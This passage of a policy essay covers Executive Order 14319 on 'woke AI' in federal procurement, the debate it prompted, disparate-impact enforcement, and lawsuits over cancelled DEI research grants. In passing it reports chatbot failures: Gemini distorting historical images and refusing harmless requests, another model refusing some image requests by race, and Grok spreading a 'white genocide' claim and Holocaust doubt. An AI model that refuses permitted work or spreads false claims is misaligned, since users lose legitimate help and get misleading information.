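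One later case favors designers who change a rule for everyone. A selective public high school in Virginia had replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for students from each middle school, partly to increase diversity. An appeals court upheld the change in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2024. Two justices dissented from the refusal, so the Court may take up the question in a future case.

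The federal government has meanwhile retreated from enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The administration argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid it. The agency that enforces Title VII then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations it funds, such as police departments. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already prevented private individuals from enforcing those rules, so the repeal left no one able to enforce them.

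An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Workers can still sue employers, but without a federal investigation they have to find and pay for the statistical evidence themselves. The federal retreat also gives employers less reason to look for bias. Kim noted in 2022 that the risk of disparate-impact claims encouraged employers to reduce biased outcomes, while the risk of disparate-treatment claims made them wary of using race to reduce them. The risk of disparate-impact claims has since fallen and the risk of disparate-treatment claims has probably grown, which moves the law toward the outcome Xiang feared.

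### Executive Order 14319

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order's preamble describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as examples of DEI in AI, along with distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex.

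The order supports this with three examples, without naming the AI models involved. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that users should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example matches a failure of Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where this was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

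These were real errors, which Google caused while trying to avoid stereotyped pictures, but they are weak evidence against critical race theory. Freeman criticized color-blind law for ignoring history, and a picture of Black Founding Fathers also ignores it by hiding who was excluded from power. Google applied a simple rule about representation without considering what the picture was for.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require vendors to pay for removing a model if the government cancels because they broke these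 terms and failed to correct the problem.

The order does not prohibit research on the theories or restrict which models a company sells to private customers. The preamble says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results, usually without revealing sensitive technical data.

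The detailed rules came from Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

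Agencies can ask vendors for more information, such as the results of bias tests and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vought exempted national security systems from the memo but encouraged agencies to follow it there too. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", and the memo never mentions critical race theory or intersectionality.

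The Pentagon followed with guidance on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*) reports that the Pentagon's purchasing chief, John Tenaglia, called compliance mandatory and supplied model contract wording that each part of the department can adapt to the risks of what it is buying.

### Arguments over the order

Supporters think a government may decide what it buys, and that taxpayers should not pay for a model that gets history wrong to serve a political aim. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, described the order as light-touch because a company can comply by disclosing how it steers its model. Vought presents the rules as a way to increase public trust.

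Some critics, such as Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, reject the order's premise. She said that the real difference was between AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Others worry that companies will change their public models to suit the government, since maintaining two versions is expensive. That would extend the order's influence well beyond federal purchases, though outsiders can't easily show why a company changed a model.

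In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) accepts the goal of neutral AI but doubts that the rules will achieve it. Vendors test their own models, users report bad answers to the vendor, and agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable. She points to Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Her organization and others told the budget office that buying Grok violated the order, but the government kept expanding its use. If she is right, officials are enforcing neutrality selectively.

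The order's principles can also conflict with its preamble. An honest answer about name-swapping experiments has to report that employers called back applicants with white names more often. Someone could describe that answer as truth-seeking or as promoting the idea of systemic racism, and Vought's memo gives no way to decide between the two descriptions. Its only example of a bias test compares answers to pairs of political questions. A model could pass such a test while giving Black men's résumés lower scores, so an agency that wanted to know about résumé scoring would have to ask about it separately.

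### Cancelled research grants

A separate policy has put pressure on research. In January 2025 Trump ordered the government to end programs linked to DEI, and agencies began cancelling grants. The administration argued that it did not have to keep paying for research that no longer matched its priorities.

Researchers at the University of California sued over cancelled grants and won a preliminary order restoring them. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, with no public dissents. This left in place lower-court rulings that the cancellations had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). The refusal sets no national precedent, and the lawsuit continues. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not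 hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) puts the grants in the appeal at $150 million, while CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) gives roughly $1 billion for the grants that lower courts had ordered restored. The larger figure may include grants that the judges restored for other reasons.

The humanities case went further because the judge issued a final decision, not a preliminary one. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Musk led, had used ChatGPT and a list of DEI keywords to choose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that they had no authority to cancel the grants and had "blatantly used" race, sex and other protected characteristics to select them, as ABC News reported in *Judge says DOGE grant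 terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). McMahon wrote that the staff had disfavored one of the projects, about Jewish women who survived Nazi persecution, for its focus on Jewish culture and women's voices. She objected to treating "the mere mention of a woman" as a sign of waste.

Other rulings show that researchers can win in court and still not get their grant money. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the National Institutes of Health had illegally cancelled hundreds of grants. Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, reports that the judge called the cuts discrimination against racial minorities and LGBTQ people. Two months later a narrow Supreme Court majority let the agency withhold the money while the case continued, reasoning that claims for grant payments probably belonged in a different court.

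In July 2026 another judge rejected one of the government's main legal grounds for cutting grants. Twenty-three states had challenged its use of a clause about "agency priorities" to cancel billions of dollars in funding for areas including crime prevention and science. Casey (2026) reports in *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause* that Judge Indira Talwani found little support for the government's reading of the clause and added that the Constitution requires Congress to state the conditions on federal money clearly.

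People applying for new grants have less protection than those who already hold one. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed the government to consider "decency" when choosing which artists to fund, though it suggested that penalizing particular viewpoints would be different. An agency that stops inviting proposals on algorithmic fairness can say it prefers other subjects. An applicant who suspects that a proposal was rejected for using the word "intersectionality" would need evidence of how the reviewers chose, and few agencies are likely to leave evidence as clear as a list of keywords.
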